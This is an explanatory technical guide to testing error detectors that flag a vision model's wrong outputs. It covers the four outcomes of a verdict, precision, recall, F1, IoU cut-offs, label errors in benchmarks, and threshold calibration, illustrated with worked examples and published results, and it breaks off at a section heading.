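# How to test whether an error detector catches a vision model's mistakes

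## What an error detector does and the four ways its verdict can turn out

A vision model takes an image and produces an output, such as a class label, a box around an object, a line of transcribed text, or an answer to a question about the picture. Some outputs are wrong, and in ordinary use nobody has the correct answers to check them against. An error detector is a second model, or a set of learned rules, that checks the outputs of the first model, called the base model, and flags those that are probably wrong so that a person or program can treat them differently. Testing a detector means measuring how many of the base model's mistakes it flags and how many correct outputs it also flags.

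Research on such detectors goes by several names, including failure detection, selective classification, safety monitoring and metacognition. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) complained in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that research communities with the same goal each used their own evaluation protocol. Anyone comparing numbers across papers therefore has to check the definitions first.

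In *Metacognitive AI*, Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) write the base model as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f(x)*, and add a second function *g* that assesses *f*. *g* may receive the image, the output, the base model's internal state, or some mixture of these. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag the output when the score exceeds a threshold. Others give only a yes or no. Many papers use the reverse of a suspicion score, a confidence score that is high when the output is probably right, so the detector flags outputs that score below the threshold.

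An error detector's flag marks the model's output as wrong, whether or not the image is unusual. Much of the research on monitoring neural networks is about detecting inputs unlike the training data, but a model can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that evaluators should judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch.

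### Kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least extra computation uses the base model's own confidence. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, a step that converts its raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that sum to one, and the detector flags any output whose largest number is low. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, assigns a probability to each successive piece of its answer. Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, use the geometric mean of these probabilities as the confidence score. The plain softmax score came out best overall in the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, even though neural networks are often wrong with high confidence. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical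 datasets and found no advanced method that consistently beat softmax. Both results are several years old, and developers of newer detectors report beating it, but softmax remains the baseline that a new detector has to beat.

A separately trained network learns the base model's mistakes from examples. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) froze an image classifier, recorded which images it classified correctly, and trained a second network to predict the result from the image. RED, an earlier system from Qiu and Miikkulainen's *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020), is added to the base classifier and also estimates the uncertainty of its own detection score. *ViLU* (2025) applies the idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with written labels.

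A probe is a smaller detector, a classifier that reads the base model's hidden states, which are the numbers passed from one layer to the next while the model computes an answer. Yao and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the pieces of an answer, trained one probe per layer, and took a vote among the probes from the five best layers. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) uses probes alongside a committee of judge models to find made-up stretches in text about an image. Probing requires access to the base model's internals, and the gain over reading its outputs can be slight. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states improved error prediction for two language models on both tasks, but by very little on the task where predictions from the outputs were already close to the maximum score.

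When a detector uses learned logical rules, people can read the reason for each flag. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier that gives each picture of a military vehicle a coarse label and a fine one. One of the learned rules marks the coarse label "tank" as an error if the fine label is none of the six tank types in the dataset. An algorithm selected the rule's conditions from training data. Conditions can also come from the output of a second model. Detectors can also combine rules with scores. The detector in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) first uses a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to estimate an error probability for each object that a model has found, and then learns rules from those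 probabilities.

A vision-language model can also act as a critic, which receives the image, the question and the base model's answer, and states whether the answer is correct. The critic may be the base model itself, called a second time, or a different model. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that error detection benefits most from a different source of evidence. On tasks that required clicking the right spot on a screen, a different model supplied such evidence better than a second call to the base model.

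### The four outcomes

For all these designs, a verdict can turn out in four ways, because the output is either wrong or correct and the detector either flags it or lets it pass. The example used throughout is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A base model labels 10,000 images and gets 800 wrong, an error rate of 8%. The detector flags 1,000 outputs, 560 of them wrong.

| | Output wrong | Output correct | Total |
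|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 errors caught (true positives) | 440 false alarms (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 240 missed errors (false negatives) | 8,760 correct outputs accepted (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

As in medical testing, "positive" here indicates the presence of what the test looks for, an error. Ferreira and colleagues use the same convention and count a rejected invalid input as a true positive.

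A test needs both incorrect and correct examples to fill both columns of the table. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language models on 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, each with exactly one planted mistake. In the harder version of the task, the model had to decide whether the chain contained an error and then name its type. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, did both correctly in 61.4% of cases. Its recall for detecting errors is at least that high, since it got no credit for flagging an error but naming the wrong type. But the benchmark contains no correct chains, so the right-hand column is empty, and a detector that objected to every chain would show no false alarms. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the task as a stress test.

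### Precision, recall, false alarm rate and F1

Detection precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong (560 of 1,000, or 56%). Detection recall is the share of wrong outputs that the detector flagged (560 of 800, or 70%). The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the detector flagged (440 of 9,200, or 4.8%).

Two of these figures count the same 440 false alarms but use different denominators. The false alarms make up 44% of the flags and 4.8% of the correct outputs, so a developer who quotes 4.8% and a reviewer who complains that nearly half the flags are false alarms are describing the same detector.

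Flagging 1,000 of the 10,000 images at random would catch about 80 errors, for a precision of 8% and a recall of 10%. The detector's precision is seven times as high. It also reduces the error rate from 8% before checking to 2.7% among the outputs it accepts, since 240 of those 9,000 are wrong.

A real detector can have precision and recall similar to those in the invented example. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a precision of 56.8% and a recall of 70.3% for one configuration of a rule-based detector that checks a language model's answers to mathematics problems. That detector flagged 31% of the answers, which implies that about a quarter of all the answers were wrong and that its false alarm rate was near 18%, almost four times the rate in the invented example. The false alarm rate depends on the base model's error rate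 as well as on the detector's precision and recall.

F1 compresses precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.70, F1 is 0.62. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of the two values. A detector that flags all 10,000 outputs has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.08. The ordinary average of the two is a misleadingly high 0.54, while F1 is 0.15. The F1 of 0.62 can also be computed from the counts, as twice the number of errors caught divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of errors, or 1,120/1,800. This calculation leaves out the 8,760 correct outputs that the detector did not flag. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, but a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful in few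 applications.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be almost as high for a detector that catches no mistakes as for one that catches many. The example detector is right on 560 errors and 8,760 correct outputs, so its accuracy is 93.2%. A detector that never flags anything is right on all 9,200 correct outputs, so its accuracy is 92%, only 1.2 percentage points lower.

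This problem appears in published results, both with methods that accept nearly every answer and with methods that reject nearly every one. Yao and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer questions about text in first-person videos, and compared ways of deciding when it should abstain. When prompted to admit uncertainty, the model still answered nearly every question, so the accuracy of its decisions to answer or abstain was 33.6%, which is its share of right answers. A trained critic rejected nearly everything and scored 63.4%, roughly the share of wrong answers. The best probe reached 73.8%, only about ten points more than rejecting every answer would score.

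Han and Zhang avoid the problem by computing the detector's accuracy separately on correct and wrong outputs, then averaging the two. Any detector that always gives the same verdict then scores 50%. On this measure their network reached 70.4%, averaged over several kinds of image, compared with 65.1% for the classifier's largest softmax value. The invented detector would score 82.6%, the mean of 70% and 95.2%. The average does not show the burden of false alarms when errors are rare, because it gives the 800 wrong outputs the same weight as the 9,200 correct ones.

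### Two sources of confusion in published figures

Some papers make "correct" the positive class. Han and Zhang label a correct output 1 and a wrong one 0, which doesn't affect their averaged accuracy but would change precision, recall and F1. With "correct" as the positive class, the example detector's precision becomes the share of accepted outputs that are correct, 97.3%. Its recall becomes the share of correct outputs that it accepted, 95.2%, and its F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.96, even though its verdicts are the same. A false positive is now a missed error, so the false positive rate is 30% instead of 4.8%. An F1 above 0.9 for an error detector is a good reason to check which class was counted as positive.

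The other confusion comes from the base model, which has a precision and a recall of its own. For a class such as "toyota", to borrow from the car example of Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, base precision is the share of images labelled "toyota" that do show a Toyota, and base recall is the share of Toyotas that received the label. A detector affects both as soon as the system erases the labels it flags. Shakarian and colleagues prove an identity for the change in precision. If *P* is the base precision for the class, *φ* the share of its labels that the detector flags and *d* the detection precision, then

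$$P_{\text{after}} - P = \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,\bigl(d - (1 - P)\bigr)$$

For a class with the proportions of the running example, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9 × (0.56 − 0.08), or 0.053, so base precision rises from 92% to 97.3%. Base precision rises whenever *d* exceeds the error rate 1 − *P*, which only requires the detector to do better than random flagging. An improvement in base precision is therefore weak evidence of a good detector. Base recall can only fall, because erasing labels never adds a correct one. The paper's formula for this loss simplifies to the false alarm rate for that class, so base recall here falls by 4.8% of its original value.

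Developers also get different detectors depending on which of the two kinds of precision they use as a training target. Kricheli and colleagues compared an older algorithm, which chose rules to raise the base model's precision, with their own, which chose rules to raise the F1 of the error class. Both algorithms could use the same conditions. On a set of 36 classes from the OpenImage collection, the older algorithm reached an error F1 of 46.5%, a neural error detector 63.7%, and the new algorithm 65.8%. On the military vehicles, the two algorithms differed by less than one point.

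## Deciding what counts as a mistake and building the test set

To fill in the table of four outcomes, an evaluator has to sort the base model's outputs into correct and wrong. This requires a reference label for each image and a rule for comparing the output with that label. The reference label is the answer the evaluator treats as true, and it usually comes from human annotators. Changing the labels or the rule can change the detector's measured recall even if its verdicts stay the same.

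### Mistakes in each kind of task

In classification, an output is wrong if it differs from the reference label. This rule works well for images that show one thing, but many photographs show several. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the validation images of ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers, and found that a third of them have more than one valid label. One photograph with the original label "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If a base model answers "computer keyboard", it is wrong under the original label but right under the new labels, any of which counts as correct.

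An object detection model outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Evaluators compare a predicted box *A* with a reference box *B* by their intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The usual cut-off for a correct box is 0.5, which is fairly lenient. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width still reaches 0.5.

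An image can contain many boxes, so the evaluator also has to decide which predicted box belongs to which object. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, uses a common procedure that takes the predicted boxes in order of confidence, highest first, and pairs each with the reference box it overlaps most, provided the IoU is at least 0.5. A predicted box is a false positive if it doesn't overlap any reference box enough or if another box has already been paired with the same pedestrian. An unpaired reference box is a missed object. When there are several classes, the class has to match too. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) sorts the wrong boxes into wrong class, poor location, both at once, duplicate, and background (IoU below 0.1 with every reference box).

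Missed objects are hard to handle when testing an error detector because there is no box to flag. A detector that judges boxes one at a time could have 100% recall and still give no warning of a pedestrian the base model never found. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* therefore counts missed objects separately. The alternative is to judge whole images, as Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) do in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They count an image as wrong if any predicted box lacks a matching reference box, or any reference box lacks a matching prediction. A flag on the image can then catch a missed object, but crowded scenes will often count as wrong. For example, a base model that has an independent 95% chance of finding each object will miss at least one in about 64% of images that contain twenty objects.

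Changing the IoU cut-off changes which boxes count as errors. In an invented example separate from the running one, a model predicts 1,000 boxes. Of these, 100 are wrong at a cut-off of 0.5, and another 100 are loosely placed, with the right class but an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75. The error detector flags 70 of the wrong boxes, 15 of the loosely placed ones and 25 of the remaining 800, for a total of 110.

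| | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boxes | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong boxes flagged | 70 | 85 |
| Detection recall | 70% | 42.5% |
| Detection precision | 64% | 77% |
| False alarm rate | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The stricter cut-off lowers recall and raises precision, even though the detector has flagged the same 110 boxes. Neither figure can therefore be compared between papers that use different cut-offs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that any single cut-off also treats a box just above it like a near-perfect one. The right cut-off depends on what the boxes are for. Counting cars in a car park needs less accurate boxes than guiding a robot's gripper. An evaluator who does not know the use can report results at two or three cut-offs.

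In segmentation, the base model gives every pixel a class, and IoU compares two sets of pixels instead of two boxes. The evaluator again picks a cut-off, but also has to choose the area over which to compute IoU. Over a whole street scene, a model can reach a high IoU on road and sky and still miss a distant cyclist. Some uses need a stricter rule than average overlap. In a test of emergency landing for drones, Guerin and colleagues counted a landing zone as wrong if it contained any unsafe pixel.

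A vision-language model that reasons in steps can make a mistake in its final answer or in an earlier step. In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) found a faulty step in 179 of 1,143 responses whose final answer was right. If the evaluator checks only final answers, a detector that correctly flags those 179 responses will be marked wrong on all of them.

### Errors and unusual inputs

Some evaluators test whether a detector flags unusual inputs, such as images with altered brightness or pictures of unfamiliar objects. This test is easy to build because the evaluator knows where each image came from and does not need to run the base model. Guerin and colleagues scored the same two detectors on flagging unusual inputs and on catching the model's mistakes, and the results show how much the choice of test matters.

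Guerin and colleagues first trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and it reached 79% accuracy on the test images. Both detectors, which they call monitors, flag an image whose features differ from those of the training images. One monitor uses features from the third layer of the classifier. The other uses features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, so it has no information about the classifier's predictions. The researchers set the thresholds so that each monitor rejected 30% of the training images. They then made copies of the 10,000 test images with different lighting.

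When scoring on model errors, they report errors caught (safety gain), missed errors (residual hazard) and false alarms (availability cost), each as a share of all images. The last two rows of the table are calculated here from their figures. In the auto-encoder's column, caught and missed errors add up to 32.4% of the images, so recall is 18.4/32.4 and the false alarm rate is 30.4/67.6.

| | Auto-encoder monitor | Classifier-feature monitor |
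|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Missed errors | 14.0% | 25.1% |
| False alarms | 30.4% | 15.4% |
| Detection recall (arithmetic) | 57% | 23% |
| False alarm rate (arithmetic) | 45% | 23% |

A detector that flags at random has a recall equal to its false alarm rate, since it treats wrong and correct outputs alike. The classifier-feature monitor is at exactly that level. The auto-encoder monitor is 12 points above it, but flags almost half of all the images to get there. (The errors add up to about 32% of the images, well above the 21% that the test accuracy implies, presumably because the altered images are in the count.)

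When Guerin and colleagues scored the monitors on how well they picked out images with altered brightness, the auto-encoder monitor had a much higher safety gain than the classifier-feature monitor. It could detect changes in lighting, but the brightness scores don't show how well either monitor finds the classifier's mistakes. One was useless for that, and the other was only slightly better than chance. Both monitors were deliberately simple, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how good monitors can get.

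In that paper the researchers declined to say which way of scoring was better. Later in 2022, in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, the same four argued against judging a detector by whether it flags out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. One of their objections is that nobody can say where "out-of-distribution" begins. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and ran a larger classifier on them. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. The images at factor 2 are plainly altered, but a detector that flagged all of them would raise a false alarm on about four out of five, because the classifier still labels those correctly.

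Guérin and colleagues tested how much a model's errors on ordinary images matter by simulating a perfect detector of unusual inputs, one that flags every unusual image and no ordinary one. They counted how many of the base model's errors it would catch, using 27 sets of unusual images and two network designs. The detector did best on sets containing objects from classes the model does not know, where every flag was justified because the model cannot be right. Even on these sets, it missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case, and the missed errors were all on ordinary images. It did worse on images with changed conditions and on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the model.

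Testing on unusual inputs can also make the wrong monitor look best. Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors and found that scoring them on model errors gave a different ranking from scoring them on unusual inputs. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, clearly had the highest recall for model errors but did not stand out in the same way on unusual inputs.

Guérin and colleagues argue for testing a detector on the base model's errors instead of using unusual inputs as a stand-in. The usual reason for the stand-in is that errors are harder to define in general. Guérin and colleagues reply that a stand-in makes sense only when the real quantity is hard to compute, and an evaluator with labelled images can easily find the errors by running the base model on them. That seems right wherever labels exist. Later work has adopted the base model's errors as the target, including *Can we Defend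 Against the Unknown?* (2024), which is about how to choose thresholds.

Unusual images still belong in the test set, as long as the base model's output determines whether each one counts as a mistake. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) built its data for CLIP this way. If CLIP still classifies a blurred or attacked image correctly, the image counts as correct, and the detector raises a false alarm if it flags it.

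### Choosing and splitting the images

The test images have to be new to both the base model and the detector. A base model makes far fewer mistakes on images it trained on. The classifier that Guérin and colleagues used in their brightened-image experiment got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong (0.25%), compared with 6.3% of the test images. Testing a detector on the training images would therefore leave very few errors to detect, and those errors would not be typical. The detector also needs images it didn't train on, because it might have memorized the answers for the others. Han and Zhang met both conditions by taking images from the validation and test sets of the base classifier's data, then using 70% of them to train the detector and 30% to test it.

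Altered copies of an image have to go in the same set as the original, whether that is the training set or the test set. If the training set contains a photograph of a dog that the base model classifies as a cat, and the test set contains a blurred copy, the base model will probably make the same mistake on both. A detector that has only memorized the photograph will then get credit for catching the mistake. Han and Zhang therefore split the original images first and put every altered version in the same set as its original. Neighbouring frames of a video also have to stay together, as do questions about the same image in visual question answering, where one image often comes with several questions.

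Natural errors should be in a separate test set from errors the evaluator induced by corrupting or attacking images. Induced errors are easy to produce, so they can easily outnumber natural ones in a pooled set. A detector can then score well by learning to recognize blur. Han and Zhang keep nine test sets for each collection of images: one with unaltered images, four with corruptions such as noise and blur, and four with attacks. But their usual summary figure averages all nine, so natural errors have a weight of one ninth. The result on the unaltered set is more relevant to someone who expects mostly ordinary photographs. Ma and colleagues report one score that distinguishes natural, corruption and attack errors and another that merges them into a single class. In the merged score, induced errors can again outweigh natural ones.

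The test set should also keep the natural error rate, or the evaluator should at least record it. Han and Zhang put equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs in every training batch, which is a sensible way to train a detector when errors are rare, but a test set with that balance gives a misleading precision. In the running example, suppose the evaluator keeps all 800 wrong outputs but only 800 of the 9,200 correct ones, picked at random. The detector still catches 560 errors, but at a false alarm rate of 4.8% it now raises about 38 false alarms instead of 440, so its precision rises from 56% to 94%. Recall and the false alarm rate do not change, so the evaluator can still calculate the true precision, but only if the natural error rate of 8% is known.

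### When the reference labels are wrong

Reference labels contain mistakes too, and even a few can distort the results, because the test compares the labels with the outputs of a model that is usually right. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 labels in the running example, or 100 labels, are wrong. Suppose also that the wrong labels are scattered at random, that they never match a wrong output, and that the detector treats the mislabeled images like any others.

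The base model is right on about 93 of the 100 mislabelled images, but each of those correct outputs counts as an error because it doesn't match the label. These false errors make up 12% of the 800 apparent errors. The detector correctly accepts about 89 of them, and each of these appears in the table as a missed error. More than a third of the 240 missed errors are therefore not errors, and the detector's real recall is 79% rather than 70%.

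Wrong labels can also agree with the base model's mistakes. This may happen when people and models both confuse two similar-looking classes, or when annotators start from a model's suggestion. If all 100 wrong labels match the model's mistakes, 100 real errors count as correct outputs. At a recall of 70%, the detector flags 70 of these errors, and each of those flags counts as a false alarm even though it is right.

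| | As measured | Wrong labels at random | Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 800 | 707 | 900 |
| Artefacts among the 800 apparent errors | – | 93 | 0 |
| Artefacts among the 440 false alarms | – | 0 | 70 |
| Detection recall | 70% | 79% | 70% |
| Detection precision | 56% | 56% | 63% |

Most real test sets will fall between the two right-hand columns. In both columns, the detector performs at least as well as measured, but this relies on the unsafe assumption that it treats mislabelled images like any others.

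A label error rate of 1% is realistic for a clean collection. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, estimates a rate of 0.8% for the CIFAR-10 test set by comparing each label with the most common answer among about 50 people. The rate is far higher for ImageNet, where Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels are incorrect and that 3.8% of the images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

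Guo used new annotations to check the images that a ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, appears to get wrong, and found that 28% have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group get wrong, 61% have a wrong label, 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object. An evaluator who built a demanding test for an error detector from images that every classifier gets wrong would mostly be collecting annotation mistakes.

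In object detection, the main problem is missing reference boxes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four standard datasets. In the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, they found 51,487 objects, while the original annotators had marked 36,781. Much of the gap comes from small objects, and part of it from different conventions about what to mark. When the count is limited to objects at least 40 pixels high whose class most annotators agreed on, the missing boxes still amount to 7.3% of the original number.

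When the base model finds one of these unmarked objects, its correct box counts as a false positive, and an error detector that accepts the box is counted as having missed an error. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, Penquitt and colleagues found that the score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose model, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the new annotations. They think this is probably because many of its apparent false positives were real objects. Models trained on KITTI's original labels lost nearly half of their scores or more, perhaps because they had learned the original annotators' habits.

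Label errors also affect vision-language tests that take their images from older collections. POPE tests whether models invent objects by asking whether a given object is in a COCO image. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel it. Among the questions with the reference answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear is a "bear". Among the "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Correcting the wrong answers and removing the ambiguous questions reduced the number of objects that one model, Ovis2-8B, had apparently overlooked from 210 to 64. An error detector tested on the original 210 "mistakes" would therefore have been scored mostly on wrong labels and ambiguous questions.

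Rechecking every label is expensive, but evaluators can find most of the label errors that distort the results without doing so. In the running example, reviewers could re-examine the 800 apparent errors and the 440 false alarms, which is 1,240 images instead of 10,000. That would uncover all of the artefacts in either column of the table. It would not uncover the 30 hidden errors that the detector also missed. Those are among the 8,760 unflagged outputs that look correct, so reviewers should also check a random sample of these outputs.

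The reviewers should not see the base model's answer. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class raised the share who chose it by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, but had no such effect on KITTI. Reviewers also need a way to mark an image as undecidable. Neuhaus and Hein dropped such cases, while Guo calculated the main result twice, counting all the undecided labels first as right and then as wrong, and got a range of 60% to 63%. Guo's method is preferable because the reader can see how much the result depends on the doubtful images.

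Even careful relabelling leaves some labels in dispute. Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can annotate a collection this large in one pass, because annotators discover unclear definitions only as they work. Anyone reporting results for an error detector should therefore state which version of the labels they used.

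Software can help find suspicious labels, but it can't yet replace the reviewers. Penquitt and colleagues tested several programs on the real label errors in their four collections. None did better than a simple baseline, which takes the predicted boxes that match no reference box and ranks them by the model's confidence. On COCO, at its best threshold, the baseline found 51% of the label errors, and 38% of its suggestions were correct.

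## Precision, recall and false alarms at a chosen threshold

When a detector gives suspicion scores, an evaluator needs a threshold before counting caught errors and false alarms. Lowering the threshold can only add flags. In the running example, a lower threshold would catch some of the 240 missed errors, but it would also add to the 440 false alarms. Recall and the false alarm rate therefore rise together. Precision usually falls because the extra flags go to outputs with lower suspicion scores.

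To choose a threshold, an evaluator can try every score in a set of labelled outputs and keep the one that best meets some aim. This calibration set has to be separate from the test set, because the chosen threshold partly fits chance features of the calibration images, which makes its results on them too good. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured this effect with simulated scores. In each trial, they used 200 calibration examples to find the threshold that accepted the most outputs while keeping errors to at most 5% of those accepted. Every chosen threshold met that limit on the calibration examples, but on new data from the same source, errors exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of the trials, depending on how common errors were.

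*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divided CIFAR-10 into six separate sets of images. It used 45,000 images to train the classifier, 2,000 to choose which version of it to keep, two sets of 1,000 to build the suspicion scores, and another 1,000 to set the thresholds. It reserved the 10,000 official test images for the final results.

### How the error rate changes precision

Let *e* be the error rate, *r* the detection recall and *f* the false alarm rate. Of *N* outputs, *eN* are wrong, and the detector flags *reN* of them. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are correct, and the detector flags *f*(1 − *e*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of errors caught divided by the number of flags, and *N* cancels:

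$$\text{precision} = \frac{re}{re + f(1-e)}$$

The hypothetical detector has a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 4.8%. In the table, both stay fixed and only the vision model's error rate changes.

| Error rate | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Missed errors | False alarms | Detection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,500 | 1,500 | 239 | 94% |
| 8% | 560 | 240 | 440 | 56% |
| 2% | 140 | 60 | 469 | 23% |

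The first row matches the balanced test set described earlier, and its 94% precision does not apply in real use. An evaluator who has measured *r* and *f* on such a set can estimate precision in use by putting the expected error rate into the formula. The formula also shows that for at least half the flags to be right, *f* cannot exceed *re*/(1 − *e*). With a recall of 70%, that limit is 6.1% at an error rate of 8%, but only 1.4% at an error rate of 2%.

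If *r* and *f* stay the same, improving the base model lowers the detector's precision. When developers cut the error rate from 8% to 2%, the share of justified flags falls from 56% to 23%. Reviewers may conclude that the detector has broken, even though it now misses only 60 errors instead of 240. In practice, *r* and *f* may change, since the remaining errors could well be harder to detect.

The same effect appears with real models. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a detector for models that locate an object by writing the coordinates of a box. They flagged the fifth of each model's answers that the detector rated most suspicious. LLaVA-1.5-7B boxed the wrong object in about 10.6% of its answers, and about one in three flags was correct. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO did so in about 3.8%, and fewer than one in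 ten flags was correct. Recall differed much less, at 61% for LLaVA and 51% for InternVL.

### A fixed review budget

A team that can check 1,000 outputs out of 10,000 can flag the 1,000 with the highest scores. This method suits an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, and it needs no labels. Cui and colleagues report their detector's results at three review budgets, averaged over five models with a mean error rate of 12.7%. The last column is calculated from their figures.

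| Review budget | Detection precision | Detection recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.2% | 39.2% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 39.3% | 62.5% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 32.7% | 77.5% | 23.1% |

As the budget increases, each additional tenth of the answers contains fewer errors. About 49% of the first tenth are wrong, compared with 29% of the second and 20% of the third. Even checking the third tenth is better than picking answers at random, which would find errors 12.7% of the time.

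The budget also limits the precision a detector can reach. Gogulapati's classifier got 708 of the 10,000 test images wrong. Flagging the 1,000 images with the lowest softmax confidence caught 425 of these errors, a precision of 42.5%. A perfect detector would have reached only 70.8%, because there were 708 errors to flag.

A fixed budget fails when the error rate changes. If a dirty lens doubles the errors in the running example to 1,600, a budget of 1,000 cannot catch more than 62.5% of them, however good the detector is. A fixed budget is also hard to keep to when images arrive one at a time, because the system cannot rank them against images it hasn't seen yet. It has to use a threshold from earlier images, so the number of flags will vary from day to day.

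### A required recall, and FPR95

When a missed error is dangerous, the evaluator can fix the recall first and accept the resulting false alarms. The usual summary is FPR95, the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the errors. For the same five models, Cui and colleagues report an FPR95 of 49% to 59%, compared with 77% to 92% for the models' own confidence in the coordinates. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate was 12% and the FPR95 was 49.1%. By the precision formula, a user who wanted 95% recall would have to review 55% of all answers, and about four in five flags would be false alarms.

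FPR95 is often this high because the threshold depends on the last few errors, the ones that look most like correct outputs. Wrong reference labels distort FPR95 particularly badly. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for the running example, that 93 of the 800 apparent errors are really correct outputs with wrong labels. A perfect detector flags the 707 real errors first. To reach 95% of 800, or 760, it must also flag 53 of the 93 mislabelled images. These look the same to it as other correct outputs, so it must flag about 57% of those too, which gives it an FPR95 of about 57%.

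If "correct" is the positive class, FPR95 is instead the share of errors that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the correct outputs. For the invented detector, that would be about 30%. Ma and colleagues report an FPR95 of 64.6% for their detector on ImageNet and 70.4% for Han and Zhang's, but they don't state which class is positive. Their detector could therefore be flagging about 65% of the correct outputs when it catches 95% of the errors, or missing about 65% of the errors when it accepts 95% of the correct outputs.

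A threshold that reached the required recall on the calibration set may fall short on new images. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, used a method called split conformal prediction to allow for this. The task was to raise an alarm on images that show fire or smoke, but the method works in the same way with wrong outputs in place of fires. Sort the scores of the *n* wrong outputs in the calibration set from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share *α* of errors, use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold and flag everything at or above it, where

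$$k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor$$

A new error's score is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions around the sorted scores, so the chance that it falls below the *k*-th is at most *α*. This holds only if the new errors come from the same source as the old ones. With 199 errors and a target of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 19 errors at the same target, *k* is zero and the system has to flag everything. Finding 19 errors takes about 240 labelled outputs at an error rate of 8% and 950 at 2%. A target of 1% needs at least 99 errors, which takes about five times as many labelled outputs.

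Sandireddy tested two fire detectors on 200 random splits of the same images, and the average miss rate met the targets of 10%, 5% and 1%. Between 1.2% and 3.0% of harmless images raised an alarm at the 5% target, and between 6.7% and 21.9% did at the 1% target. Some fires had a score of zero because the model had found nothing, so only a threshold of zero would catch them. The guarantee on the miss rate applies to the average over many calibration sets, so the miss rate from a single calibration can slightly exceed the target.

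A developer with very few examples of errors can more easily choose a threshold for a target false alarm rate, because this requires only correct outputs. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a failure monitor for robots, sets its thresholds using only successful runs. This limits false alarms but leaves recall unknown.

### The highest F1

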